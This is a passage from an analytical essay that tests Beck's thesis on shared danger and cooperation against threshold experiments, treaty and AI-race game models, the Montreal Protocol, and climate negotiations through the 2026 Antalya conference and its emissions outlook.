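Better science can help states cooperate, but only if it narrows the uncertainty a great deal. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg kept the average limit at 150 and narrowed the range. No group avoided the loss when the limit lay between 135 and 165 or between 140 and 160, but four in ten did when it lay between 145 and 155. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a warning halfway through the game would help groups that had started with little information. Their 240 players, in groups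 of six, first heard that the limit lay somewhere between $0 and $240. Of the ten groups that received no warning, three contributed at least $120, the expected value of the limit. Of the ten that learned halfway through that the limit lay between $108 and $132, seven did. With so few groups, the difference could be due to chance, and only two of the ten warned groups contributed the full $132 ($22 per player) that would have made them safe.

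These experiments are games played by students for small sums. The players face no campaigners who shame them or voters who punish them, so the experiments leave out most of what Beck thought would turn fear into action. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier work in which groups facing an uncertain limit cooperated more than groups facing no limit. Expecting a catastrophe does lead people to cooperate more, then, but in these experiments they seldom cooperated enough to prevent it.

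### Races

A free-rider welcomes other countries' success, but a racer wants to arrive first and sees a rival's caution as a chance to overtake. The standard model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

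A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. When n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each sets its safety at μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams are only half as hostile (e = 0.5), both choose complete safety and the risk disappears. The teams face the same disaster and fear it equally in every case, but the outcome depends on how much they dread one another.

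In Barrett's treaty model, two countries can always sustain cooperation, because each can stop cutting emissions if the other cheats. Having only two competitors is less reassuring in a race for a decisive technology, because the team that loses may have no later round in which to retaliate.

Information can also make a race more dangerous. If each of the two hostile teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learns its own capability, the risk of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, and it stays there if they also learn each other's. A weak team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to compensate, and a strong team that sees its rival close behind does the same. Beck claims that danger forces enemies to communicate, but in this model, enemies who share information about their progress may end up less safe. However, the teams in the model cannot make agreements, which in practice are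 the main reason for talking.

More recent models let the players respond to each other over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while the highest safe level of capability gradually rises. The firms can go on racing forever if the risk of a common disaster is low, but they don't race if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back, the opposite of what the earlier model suggests about secrecy, probably because a firm that can watch its rival can also reward restraint.

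The result on high risk supports Beck, because danger leads even selfish rivals to cooperate, as he said it would. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could drive states towards a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But cooperation depends on the rivals agreeing that the risk is high. Beck's own "clash of risk cultures" gives reason to doubt that they will, and a government that believes the danger is small will race against one that believes it is great.

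Sharing a danger can weaken the case for caution. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies choose in each round between a safe step that moves them forward by 1 and an unsafe step that moves them forward by 1.5. Unsafe steps increase only a company's own risk of losing everything it has won, so a careful company can protect itself. If one company's accident would ruin both, caution would protect a company less, because a careless competitor could still ruin it.

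*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two equal players racing under a common risk. The paper describes this as consistent with the rivalry between the United States and China, but acknowledges that other states and private companies may also be in the race. In a planned extension, players who invest different amounts in safety run different risks, which creates what the paper calls a "saviour premium". A government that thinks itself more careful than its rival might therefore have a reason to win that it can present, perhaps sincerely, as concern for humanity.

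### Ways out

The most common reply is that states deal with each other repeatedly, so a country that cheats today can expect to suffer for it later. Game theorists have shown that such threats can sustain cooperation among any number of sufficiently patient players. Barrett objects that large groups will not carry out the threat. Suppose that one of five countries, with the same costs and benefits as before, fails to cut and then makes amends by cutting alone for one period. Each of the other four gets 1 from the offender's cut. If they forgave it at once and everyone cut, they would get 0.5 each, so they go through with the punishment. In a group of six, forgiving would give each country 1.5 and punishing still only 1, so they forgive. Because everyone can foresee this, the threat deters nobody, and the limit is again five countries.

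Punishments that do less harm to the punisher could deter more. One option is a ban on trade with outsiders. The economist William Nordhaus has suggested a club of countries that give each other trade benefits which outsiders do not get. Once the loss of trade outweighs the gain from free-riding, each country wants to join as long as it expects others to. Ruhr University Bochum's slides on Barrett's later paper, *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), describe the result as a tipping point, where outsiders stay out until membership reaches a certain level and then join quickly. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) concludes that linking trade to a common danger creates, at best, a game of this kind, so countries may still get stuck below the tipping point. Barrett's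 *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) also warns that severe trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. If one country in five refuses to join, few governments will want to stop trading with all of them.

Governments can also pay each other to cooperate. By 1900, hunting at sea was destroying the fur seal herds of the North Pacific, which bred on American and Russian islands. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, acting for Canada, banned hunting at sea, and the owners of the islands gave the others a share of the skins they took on land. The herds recovered, and Barrett, in *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, lists this redistribution among the reasons for the treaty's success, along with measures to keep members in and newcomers out. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* applies a similar idea to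 the climate, with a common fund that pays members back for cutting emissions. Such a fund gives members good reasons to stay and comply, but a country can still decline to pay in at the start. Beck's theory largely leaves out payments, although they seem to bring reluctant states into a treaty more reliably than fear does.

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, doubted that people had to wait for a treaty before cooperating. She had studied villages that managed pastures, forests and fisheries for generations without a central authority or private owners. At Alanya in Turkey, fishermen who had once fought over the best spots drew lots for them every September and then moved along one place each day, so that everyone got a turn. The fisherman whose turn it was would notice anyone who took his spot.

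Ostrom later applied these findings to the climate, calling for governance with many centres, in which cities, regions, companies and groups of states each act at their own level. A city that replaces its diesel buses gets cleaner air at once, whatever other cities do, so it gains more from acting alone than the treaty model assumes. People in smaller groups can also watch each other, build trust and copy what works. Beck hoped for something similar from cities, and diplomats use a version of this approach when a few large emitters settle terms among themselves before a world conference. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, note that many people saw the American and Chinese climate announcement before the Paris conference as an example of this.

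Ostrom admitted that many separate efforts can undercut each other, for example when a strict region drives its factories into a lax one. Barrett points out that states also lack the government backing that the fishermen at Alanya had. Turkish law gave their cooperative its authority, and the government stood behind them even if it rarely interfered. Being small also helped the villages cooperate. A fisherman at Alanya knew the man whose fishing spot he had taken, whereas a driver in Texas does not know a farmer in Bangladesh.

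The most fundamental objection to the models is that they take each country's interests as given, when governments can change their minds about what they want. The German political scientist Thomas Risse, drawing on Habermas, argued in 2000 that diplomats sometimes stop bargaining and try to persuade each other of what is true or right. Communication does help in laboratory experiments. Hurlstone and colleagues describe one in which rich and poor players started on unequal terms, and groups avoided disaster far more often when the rich could announce that they would make up the difference. But *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that talking did not sway real free-riders, and Barrett and Dannenberg's players used talk to get others to pay.

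Beck's first example of a danger without borders, the acid rain that was killing Scandinavian forests, shows how a government can change its mind. In the 1970s Norway and Sweden pressed their neighbours to reduce sulphur emissions, and West Germany resisted. It changed sides in 1982, and in 1985, 21 states in eastern and western Europe promised to cut their sulphur emissions by at least 30 percent. Scandinavian arguments and research had helped bring about the German change, but by 1982 the Germans had also found that their own forests were sick. Britain, where the wind carried much of the sulphur out to sea and on to Norway, heard the same arguments and refused to sign. The arguments changed governments' views of what they stood to lose at home much more readily than they made governments care about losses abroad.

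### The treaty that saved the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the best case for the view that a global danger can make states cooperate. The danger was invisible, and CFCs had seemed ideal because they were neither flammable nor toxic. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids. After Rowland and Molina published their hypothesis in 1974 that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer, American shoppers bought fewer spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. Canada and the Scandinavian countries took similar steps. The large producers in Britain and France resisted, and production soon rose again as other uses grew.

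In March 1985 governments signed an ozone convention in Vienna that committed them to little beyond research. Two months later three British scientists reported that each spring the ozone over Antarctica fell far below its former level. Satellite pictures of the "ozone hole" were shown around the world. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, with ten more years for poorer countries.

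Governments then kept tightening the rules. In London in 1990 they agreed to end the use of CFCs altogether, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward. Rich countries stopped by the end of 1995 and poorer ones by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty. The ozone layer should recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica a few decades later.

The treaty goes a little beyond binding commitment and includes an element of shared authority. A two-thirds majority can speed up the agreed cuts for all members, including those that vote against the change. Few environmental treaties give a majority that power, though in practice the members have reached these decisions by consensus.

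The Montreal Protocol also fits Beck's idea that people act on the expectation of disaster. In September 1987 scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole, so the negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their calculations and acted on a forecast. The public had been worried for more than a decade before the treaty, and the parties dealt with the danger itself, not with something more convenient. By the causal tests applied to every case here, the evidence that danger led to cooperation is much stronger for Montreal than for the Greek and Turkish earthquakes.

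The only test that raises doubt is the remaining one, whether the parties had other reasons to act. Barrett argues that a CFC ban was worth so much more to rich countries than it cost that each would have wanted one even if no other country had followed (in his model, b exceeded c). The people most at risk from extra ultraviolet light were fair-skinned and lived mainly in the countries that made most of the CFCs. DuPont, a large American producer, also had something to gain. It came out in favour of international limits in 1986, when it already faced the prospect of stricter rules at home. It could expect to sell the replacements, and worldwide rules would stop foreign competitors from undercutting it with CFCs.

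Poorer countries had less to gain, and the danger alone was not enough to make them join. China and India joined only after the London meeting had set up a fund to pay for their switch away from CFCs. The treaty also banned trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and allowed for later bans on products that contained them. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars and planned to make CFCs itself, joined in 1992. Barrett and Dannenberg think these trade rules made every country want to join provided the others did.

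The danger itself also mattered, because without public fear of skin cancer no government would have set the rules that made it worthwhile to look for substitutes for CFCs. Good substitutes were not yet available, and DuPont had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when it expected no further regulation. It resumed the search in 1986. After the Montreal Protocol guaranteed a market, substitutes came faster and more cheaply than almost anyone had predicted. Some electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with a solvent made from citrus peel. Fear put the ozone layer on the agenda, the modest cost of protecting it made a strong treaty possible, and the trade rules and the fund then brought in the countries that neither fear nor cost would have moved. This supports Beck's weaker claim, that danger opens a chance which governments may or may not take.

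Later events also suggest that the cost of acting and the design of the treaty matter more than the size of the danger. Many of the replacement chemicals were HFCs, which spared the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, in Kigali, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut these as well, with a timetable, payments and restrictions on trade with non-members. The same governments had accepted nothing so strict for carbon dioxide, which also causes climate change. But HFCs were a small group of products with known alternatives, and the arrangements for replacing them already existed. Eight years earlier, Barrett had recommended dividing the climate problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

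## Climate diplomacy from Rio to Antalya

When governments agreed in Kigali to cut HFCs, they could use a treaty that already worked. For carbon dioxide, which comes from almost all economic activity, they had to invent new arrangements, which they have since rebuilt twice. Climate diplomacy is the longest test of Beck's thesis. People cause the danger themselves, nearly every government has acknowledged it, and delegates have met to discuss it almost every year since 1995.

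### The convention of 1992

In June 1992 governments met in Rio de Janeiro to sign the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. They agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not say how much warming would be dangerous. Rich countries and the former Soviet bloc were to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and the rich countries also promised money to poorer ones. Poorer countries had to report their emissions and make climate plans. The European Community wanted the target to be binding, but the United States refused, and President George H. W. Bush signed only after negotiators had weakened the wording. Almost every state has since joined.

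The convention is legally binding, so it formally reaches the third degree of cooperation, binding commitment. But it required states to do little more than report to one another, which made it closer to a common statement in practice. American emissions rose by more than a tenth in the 1990s. Together, the rich countries and the former Soviet bloc did return to 1990 levels, but only because industry had collapsed in Russia and its neighbours.

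The members have never agreed on how to vote. At their first yearly conference (a "conference of the parties", or COP), in Berlin in 1995, oil exporters including Saudi Arabia opposed a rule allowing majority decisions. Every conference since has worked under draft rules and can adopt a decision only if no country formally objects. In practice, much depends on how the chair handles objections. In Cancún in 2010 the Mexican chair overruled Bolivia's objection, and in Dubai in 2023 the chair declared a decision adopted before the negotiators for the small island states had reached the room.

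### Kyoto

In Kyoto in December 1997, the rich countries and the former Soviet bloc accepted the binding targets that Bush had refused. They were to cut their emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels, on average, from 2008 to 2012. The European Union promised 8 percent, the United States 7 and Japan 6, while Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level. A country could buy spare allowances from others. If it still missed its target, it had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30 percent penalty.

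The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 five months earlier against any treaty that exempted poorer countries. President Bill Clinton never asked it to approve Kyoto, and his successor, George W. Bush, rejected the treaty in 2001. Without the United States, the treaty could come into force only if Russia joined. Russia did so in 2004, after the EU agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. Russia also hoped to sell its huge surplus of emission allowances, which it had because its industry had shrunk. These motives explain Russia's decision better than fear of warming does.

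Canada had promised to cut its emissions by 6 percent, but by 2011 they were about a sixth higher than in 1990. That December its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave the Kyoto Protocol because compliance would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Leaving took a year's notice, and Canada never faced the penalty for missing its target. Japan and Russia stayed but refused targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. So many governments were slow to ratify the second-period targets that these came into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period.

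The countries that stayed bound by their targets met them, some by buying allowances. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Most of the growth came from countries without targets, above all China, which overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006. Barrett's model of treaties predicts much of this, since few countries accepted costly duties and one of them withdrew when it faced the expense.

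The European Union fits the model less well. It could have followed Canada, but in 2005 it set up a market in which power stations and factories need an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and it has since reduced the total number of allowances. The EU's emissions are now more than a third below their 1990 level. Member states cannot opt out, and the EU's court can fine those that break its climate laws. This is shared authority, the fourth degree, but as with the euro, it developed among allies.

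### Copenhagen

In December 2009 more than 100 heads of state and government went to Copenhagen to agree on what should follow Kyoto. On the last evening President Barack Obama walked into a meeting between the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, and the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa, and the five settled on a text of about three pages. They recognized a limit of two degrees of warming, invited each country to list its own target, and recorded a promise by rich countries to raise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020. Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan, Tuvalu and others would not accept a deal that five governments had made without them, so the conference "took note" of it instead of adopting it.

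Copenhagen failed to produce a replacement for Kyoto. China and India had refused limits that outsiders could enforce, and the United States would accept none that exempted them. But the five leaders had found an arrangement that each could accept, in which countries were free to choose their own limits, and the following year the conference in Cancún adopted most of what they had written.

Rich countries first met their goal of providing $100 billion a year in climate finance in 2022, two years late. A draft from the Antalya conference, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), records that they exceeded the goal by a growing margin in each of the next two years. By then, poorer countries had spent more than a decade citing the promise as evidence of bad faith.

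### Pledge and review

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 made the Copenhagen method permanent. Governments agreed to hold warming well below two degrees and to pursue a limit of 1.5 degrees. Every five years each state sets its own target, which should be stronger than its last, and it regularly reports its progress to the others.

States have a legal duty to submit a target and to report, but not to meet the target. This distinction nearly prevented the agreement's adoption on the conference's final afternoon. American lawyers noticed that the text said rich countries "shall" take the lead with cuts across their whole economies, not "should" as they had expected. With "shall", Obama would have needed the Senate's approval, which he could not get. An official read out the change to "should" among a list of minor corrections, and the conference adopted the agreement minutes later.

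Paris therefore reaches the third degree for its procedures but only the second for emissions cuts. In exchange for this weaker duty, governments got a treaty that nearly every state could join. Iran, Libya and Yemen signed but have not ratified it.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Donald Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and Joe Biden rejoined the following February. Trump gave notice again on returning to office in January 2025, and US membership ended on 27 January 2026. That month he also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention, which no state has ever left. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect one year after the UN receives formal notice, so the United States was still a member during the Antalya conference. Biden needed only a letter to rejoin Paris, but lawyers disagree about whether a later president could return to the convention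 without a new Senate vote.

Other governments have not followed Trump out, but most missed the February 2025 deadline for new pledges. By 9 November 2026, 163 members had submitted theirs, according to the Antalya draft.

### From Dubai to Belém

National pledges deal with emissions, and for almost three decades the conferences avoided naming the fuels that cause most of them. In Dubai in 2023, at a conference chaired by the head of the United Arab Emirates' national oil company, governments called for a "just, orderly and equitable" move away from fossil fuels in energy systems. The call was one of a list of measures to which each country could contribute in its own way. Even so, the oil exporters had fought it, and campaigners treated it as a breakthrough.

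Money dominated the next conference, in Baku, where governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035. Daily Sabah's *COP31 in Türkiye seen as opportunity to revive climate action* also reports a wider target of $1.3 trillion from all sources. India protested that the chair had ignored its request to speak and declared the goal adopted.

In November 2025 the conference met in Belém, in the Brazilian Amazon. According to the American think tank C2ES, it was the first without an official US delegation since governments adopted the convention. More than 80 countries wanted a road map for moving away from fossil fuels, but Saudi Arabia, Russia and others refused. The final text, called the *mutirão* (a Brazilian word for a communal effort), did not mention fossil fuels. The Brazilian chair promised to write a road map on his own authority. Governments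 promised to triple funding by 2035 for adaptation, meaning protection against floods, droughts and heat.

Brazil presented COP30 as a success. According to the UN climate secretariat's meeting summary (UNFCCC, 2026), the Brazilian presidency counted 56 decisions and described them as consensual. But Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) records complaints from Panama, Uruguay and several others that the chair had declared a decision on adaptation adopted while their delegates were raising their flags to object. He said he had not known, but the decision stood. IISD's *Challenging COP 30 talks elude consensus on fossil fuels, deforestation* traces the bad temper of the talks to a growing emphasis on national sovereignty and domestic red lines. The planet had just had its first full year above 1.5 degrees of warming, and this more visible danger had made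 the negotiators more suspicious of one another.

### Antalya

Turkey and Australia both wanted to host COP31, so Turkey hosted the conference in Antalya and Australia led the negotiations. It opened on 9 November 2026 and was due to close on the 20th, but ended on the 22nd without a cover decision, after the longest session in the history of the talks.

According to allAfrica's *COP31 Collapses As Nations Disagree Over Fossil Fuel Transition*, the draft of 16 November called for faster efforts to phase out fossil fuels. It also noted that rich countries' past emissions had used up about four fifths of the carbon budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees, and mentioned a call for those countries to reach net zero by 2030, some twenty years before most of them plan to. Later versions dropped the passage on fossil fuels and a target of $120 billion a year for adaptation.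 The final version referred to the Dubai agreement without naming fossil fuels. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) explains that it did mention carbon capture and storage, which opponents saw as an excuse to keep producing oil and gas.

In the closing session the EU, Britain, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others refused to accept this text. Darragh O'Brien, the Irish minister who spoke for the EU, called it "unconscionable" to adopt a climate decision that did not refer to fossil fuels, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft*. The African Group disliked the text, mainly because of what it left out on finance, but was prepared to accept it.

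The governments that cast the final veto therefore wanted a stronger text, while the oil exporters had already kept the words "fossil fuels" out of the draft. Who deserves the blame is disputed. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, write for the Third World Network, which usually sides with developing countries. They report that the EU threatened to walk out and claimed that 130 countries supported a road map, although the Arab Group, the African Group and several others did not. According to Turkish presidency officials, whose version appears in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and the EU then raised objections about trade. Neither account settles the matter, because Chatterjee and Kung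 rely on unnamed sources and the Turkish officials had to explain a failed conference. Both suggest that the dispute went beyond whether to mention fossil fuels.

At the end, nobody was arguing about the danger. The final draft acknowledged that the world would pass 1.5 degrees, and the Europeans, Africans and Arabs were apparently willing to accept that sentence. They disagreed about who should act and who should pay, which Beck's account of enforced cooperation does little to explain. The Marshall Islands' refusal also shows that the most exposed states do not always take whatever cooperation they can get. The country's highest natural point is only about ten metres above the sea, but it feared that a weak text would become the starting point for the next one.

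Counts of what the conference did adopt differ. The Turkish presidency counted agreement on 36 agenda items, while Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* counts 46 decisions under the convention, Kyoto and Paris together. The UN climate secretariat gave no total. As ABC Color's *Simon Stiell destaca "importantes avances" en la COP31 pese a su colapso* (2026) reports, it spoke only of progress on a significant number of 165 items. The secretariat's head, Stiell (2026), in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, then listed the main decisions:

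- The Adaptation Fund, which dates from the Kyoto years, will serve only the Paris Agreement.
- The poorest countries get a platform to help them carry out their adaptation plans.
- Talks on a "just transition", meaning help for workers and regions that depend on fossil fuels, continue for three more years, and a mechanism for it starts in stages.
- Work on climate finance and on measuring adaptation goes on under agreed arrangements.

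Governments agreed on how to administer help but, according to Chatterjee and Kung, not on the work programme for cutting emissions, guidance for the content of national pledges or reform of their own decision-making. Under the draft rules, these unresolved items move automatically to the next conference, in Addis Ababa in 2027.

The financial help was modest too. Governments could not agree on the baseline for tripling adaptation money, so the value of the promise is uncertain. By the time of the Antalya conference, 119 developing countries had requested a total of $2.8 billion from the fund for climate damage. Turkey alone signed investment and financing agreements there worth more than $26 billion, including a memorandum with China on renewable energy worth about $15 billion.

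### Emissions and projected warming

The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024, according to the annual *Emissions Gap Report* that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published a few weeks before Antalya. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016. Growth has therefore slowed by about half but has not clearly stopped.

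UNEP also estimates warming by 2100 under different assumptions. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the latest figures, and *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), from the Dutch government research agency PBL, gives those for the two years before.

| Year of UNEP's report | Warming if current policies continue | Warming if governments carry out their pledges |
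|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

If governments also reached their long-term goals of net-zero emissions, the latest estimate would fall to about 2.1 degrees. The outlook under the pledges worsened in 2026 because the United States had formally left Paris and scientists had revised past emissions upwards, according to the UNEP report's co-author Anne Olhoff in Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. The American withdrawal also made the gap between promises and policies look smaller, because UNEP had removed the unmet US pledge from its calculations. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, the largest increase of any country. Turkey, the host of the conference, had the next-largest increase.

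It is harder to say how much has changed since Paris. Stiell claims that without UN cooperation the world would be heading for well over four degrees, compared with 2.6 now, but the lower figure assumes that every government keeps its word. UNEP starts from a lower baseline. *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, a Tạp chí Môi trường article on UNEP's 2025 report, puts projections at 3 to 3.5 degrees when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Current policies would lead to 2.8 degrees, an improvement of 0.2 to 0.7 of a degree in ten years. This is a real gain, since every tenth of a degree matters to farmers and coral reefs, but it is much smaller than the one Stiell claims.

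The remaining task is also larger than the progress made so far. UNEP no longer considers it possible to stay within 1.5 degrees with little or no overshoot. On the lowest path it still thinks possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 degrees in mid-century and then falls. That would require emissions to drop by 45 percent by 2035, while current pledges, if fully carried out, would cut them by 11 to 15 percent.

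### Acting without consensus

Since any government can block a decision at the UN conferences, those that want to go further have looked for ways around them.

In 2019 a group of law students at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu started a campaign to bring climate change before the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. Vanuatu's government took up the idea, and in 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the court for an opinion. On 23 July 2025 the judges held unanimously that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. The court also said that a state's national pledge under the Paris Agreement must reflect its highest possible ambition. A state that breaches its duties may owe compensation, and licensing or subsidising fossil fuels may count as a breach.

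This comes closer to Beck's theory than any conference does. The students belonged to a public that had formed around a danger, and they made the world's most powerful states answer a question about what they owed to strangers. The court also recognized a duty outside the climate treaties, so a state cannot escape it simply by leaving them. But the opinion is not binding, and the United States has not accepted the court's general jurisdiction since the 1980s. In Belém the Arab Group opposed mentioning the opinion in the final text. The opinion will probably have its main effect through national courts, where citizens can cite it against their own governments.

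The European Union took a blunter approach. Its factories must pay for the carbon dioxide they emit, and many could have moved abroad or lost business to foreign competitors that pay nothing. Since January 2026 the EU has therefore required importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity to cover the emissions from making these goods, at a price tied to the European carbon market. Importers can deduct any carbon price the producer paid at home. Poland voted against the charge but could not block it alone, because EU governments approved it by majority vote.

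The deduction gives other governments a reason to copy the policy, because they can collect the money themselves instead of leaving it to Brussels. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to Europe, passed a climate law in 2025 that provides for its own carbon market. The charge works much like the trade measures in the Montreal Protocol, and Turkey could respond to it without becoming more worried about the climate. But many developing countries see the charge as protectionism that makes them pay for a problem Europe did far more to cause. In Antalya they wanted the cover decision to address such trade measures. The charge may therefore have made it harder to agree on a text, though it may also have pushed Turkey towards a carbon market. It is not a clear case of Beck's "fake cosmopolitanism", since European companies pay the same price, but its critics have had no vote on it.

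The third approach is to leave reluctant countries out. In April 2026 Colombia and the Netherlands invited governments to Santa Marta, a Colombian port that exports coal, to discuss how to stop using fossil fuels. C2ES notes that the Brazilian chair of COP30 had welcomed the plan because it would help him prepare his road maps. No country could veto the discussion, and a government that depends on coal exports was willing to host it. Such a group can work out how a country might replace its coal revenue, but it cannot cut the emissions of countries outside it, which in this case included the United States, China, Russia and the Gulf states.

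In Antalya, a broader group of about 80 countries agreed to aim to get 35 percent of the energy that people and businesses use from electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Electric cars and heat pumps can replace petrol and gas, so the goal would achieve part of the shift away from fossil fuels that the cover decision did not mention. It was easier to agree on because it calls for building things without closing any. Like the Santa Marta discussions, it is at most a common statement.

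### Treaty, fear, price and rivalry

Projected warming has fallen, and there are at least four explanations. The UN climate secretariat credits the treaties. Beck's theory would attribute the fall to the shared danger. Many energy analysts credit cheap solar panels and batteries, and others credit competition between states for the industries of the future. The explanations overlap, but they differ on when and where progress should have occurred.

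There is little sign that countries that joined the Kyoto Protocol did better than those that stayed out, as they should have if the treaty had been decisive. The United States never ratified it, yet American emissions fell by more than a tenth between 2005 and 2019, mainly because power companies replaced coal with cheap gas. Canada did ratify it, and its emissions hardly changed. The timing of the slowdown in emissions growth does not fit the Paris Agreement particularly well either. Growth in emissions from fossil fuels had already almost stopped between 2014 and 2016, before the agreement came into force, largely because China's coal boom had ended.

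The treaty's defenders can point to less direct effects. It gave ministries a timetable, and it gave campaigners and courts a promise to hold governments to. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) summarises UNEP's evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and many of these policies appear in pledges under Paris. A year earlier, UNEP also credited the agreement with encouraging renewable energy, as Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports. This is plausible, but governments might have passed many of the same laws without Paris, and no one can observe what they would have done.

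Price explains more of what has happened recently. Stiell himself says that renewables made up more than 85 percent of the power capacity added worldwide in 2025, and that more than 90 percent of new projects produce electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels. UNEP notes that solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts. Two changes in 2024 needed neither a treaty nor much concern about the climate. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels, equal to more than a third of its existing generating capacity, because households and factories wanted to escape expensive and unreliable grid power. Ethiopia, the next host of the UN conference, banned imports of petrol and diesel cars because it was struggling to pay for fuel.

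But solar power was expensive for decades, and it needed buyers before it made commercial sense. The largest early market was Germany, where a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2000 that guaranteed producers a high price for twenty years. Households paid for it through a surcharge on their electricity bills until 2022. The Greens had grown out of the movement against nuclear power and had gained support after Chernobyl. The law is probably the best evidence for Beck in the history of climate policy. People who feared two global dangers, nuclear accidents and climate change, accepted a cost whose benefits went mostly to strangers, including Pakistani factory owners. They did so through a national law, without any concession from a foreign government. The German government also hoped to create an export industry, so fear was not the only motive.

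The export industry grew up mainly in China, where local and national authorities supported manufacturers with cheap loans and land. Chinese companies now make more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels and most of its batteries. The United States responded with large subsidies in 2022, most of which Trump has since cut back, and the EU put extra tariffs on Chinese electric cars in 2024. Rivalry made the panels cheap, though tariffs now keep some of them out of rich countries. Rivalry also explains, as free-riding does not, why China spent heavily on goods that make the whole world safer, since it expected to sell them. Beck was right that self-interest could serve the climate, but the boom would probably have happened even if China and the United States had never discussed warming.

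From this record, I think the danger mattered most at the beginning, in a few rich countries with strong environmental movements. Price and rivalry have been the main influences since then, while the treaties have kept climate change on the agenda and made some governments report their figures.

Cheap solar power has so far mostly met new demand for electricity instead of replacing the fuels people already burn. Fossil fuel emissions still rose by 0.4 to 1.1 percent in 2025, and China leads the world in both installing solar panels and building coal-fired power stations. Closing a working coal plant costs its owner money even where new solar power is cheaper, and when a country closes its plants early, most of the benefit goes to other countries. Someone has to persuade or pay owners to close their plants, and governments left Antalya without agreement on either.

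## AI summits and their declarations, 2023 to 2026

Climate diplomacy has provided more than thirty years of evidence about Beck's thesis, but governments began serious talks about the dangers of AI only in 2023. Beck had warned in 2006 that artificial intelligence and other new technologies needed measures "at a global level". More specifically, he feared an "individualization of war", in which small groups or even single people might gain a power to kill that only armies had had before.

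Beck doubted that societies could learn to handle such technologies by trial and error, because nobody can try out just a little genetic modification or a little nuclear energy. He expected people to divide into two camps, one that treats a technology as safe until it is proven dangerous and one that does not treat it as safe until it is proven harmless. He left open the question of how governments on opposite sides could agree on binding standards.

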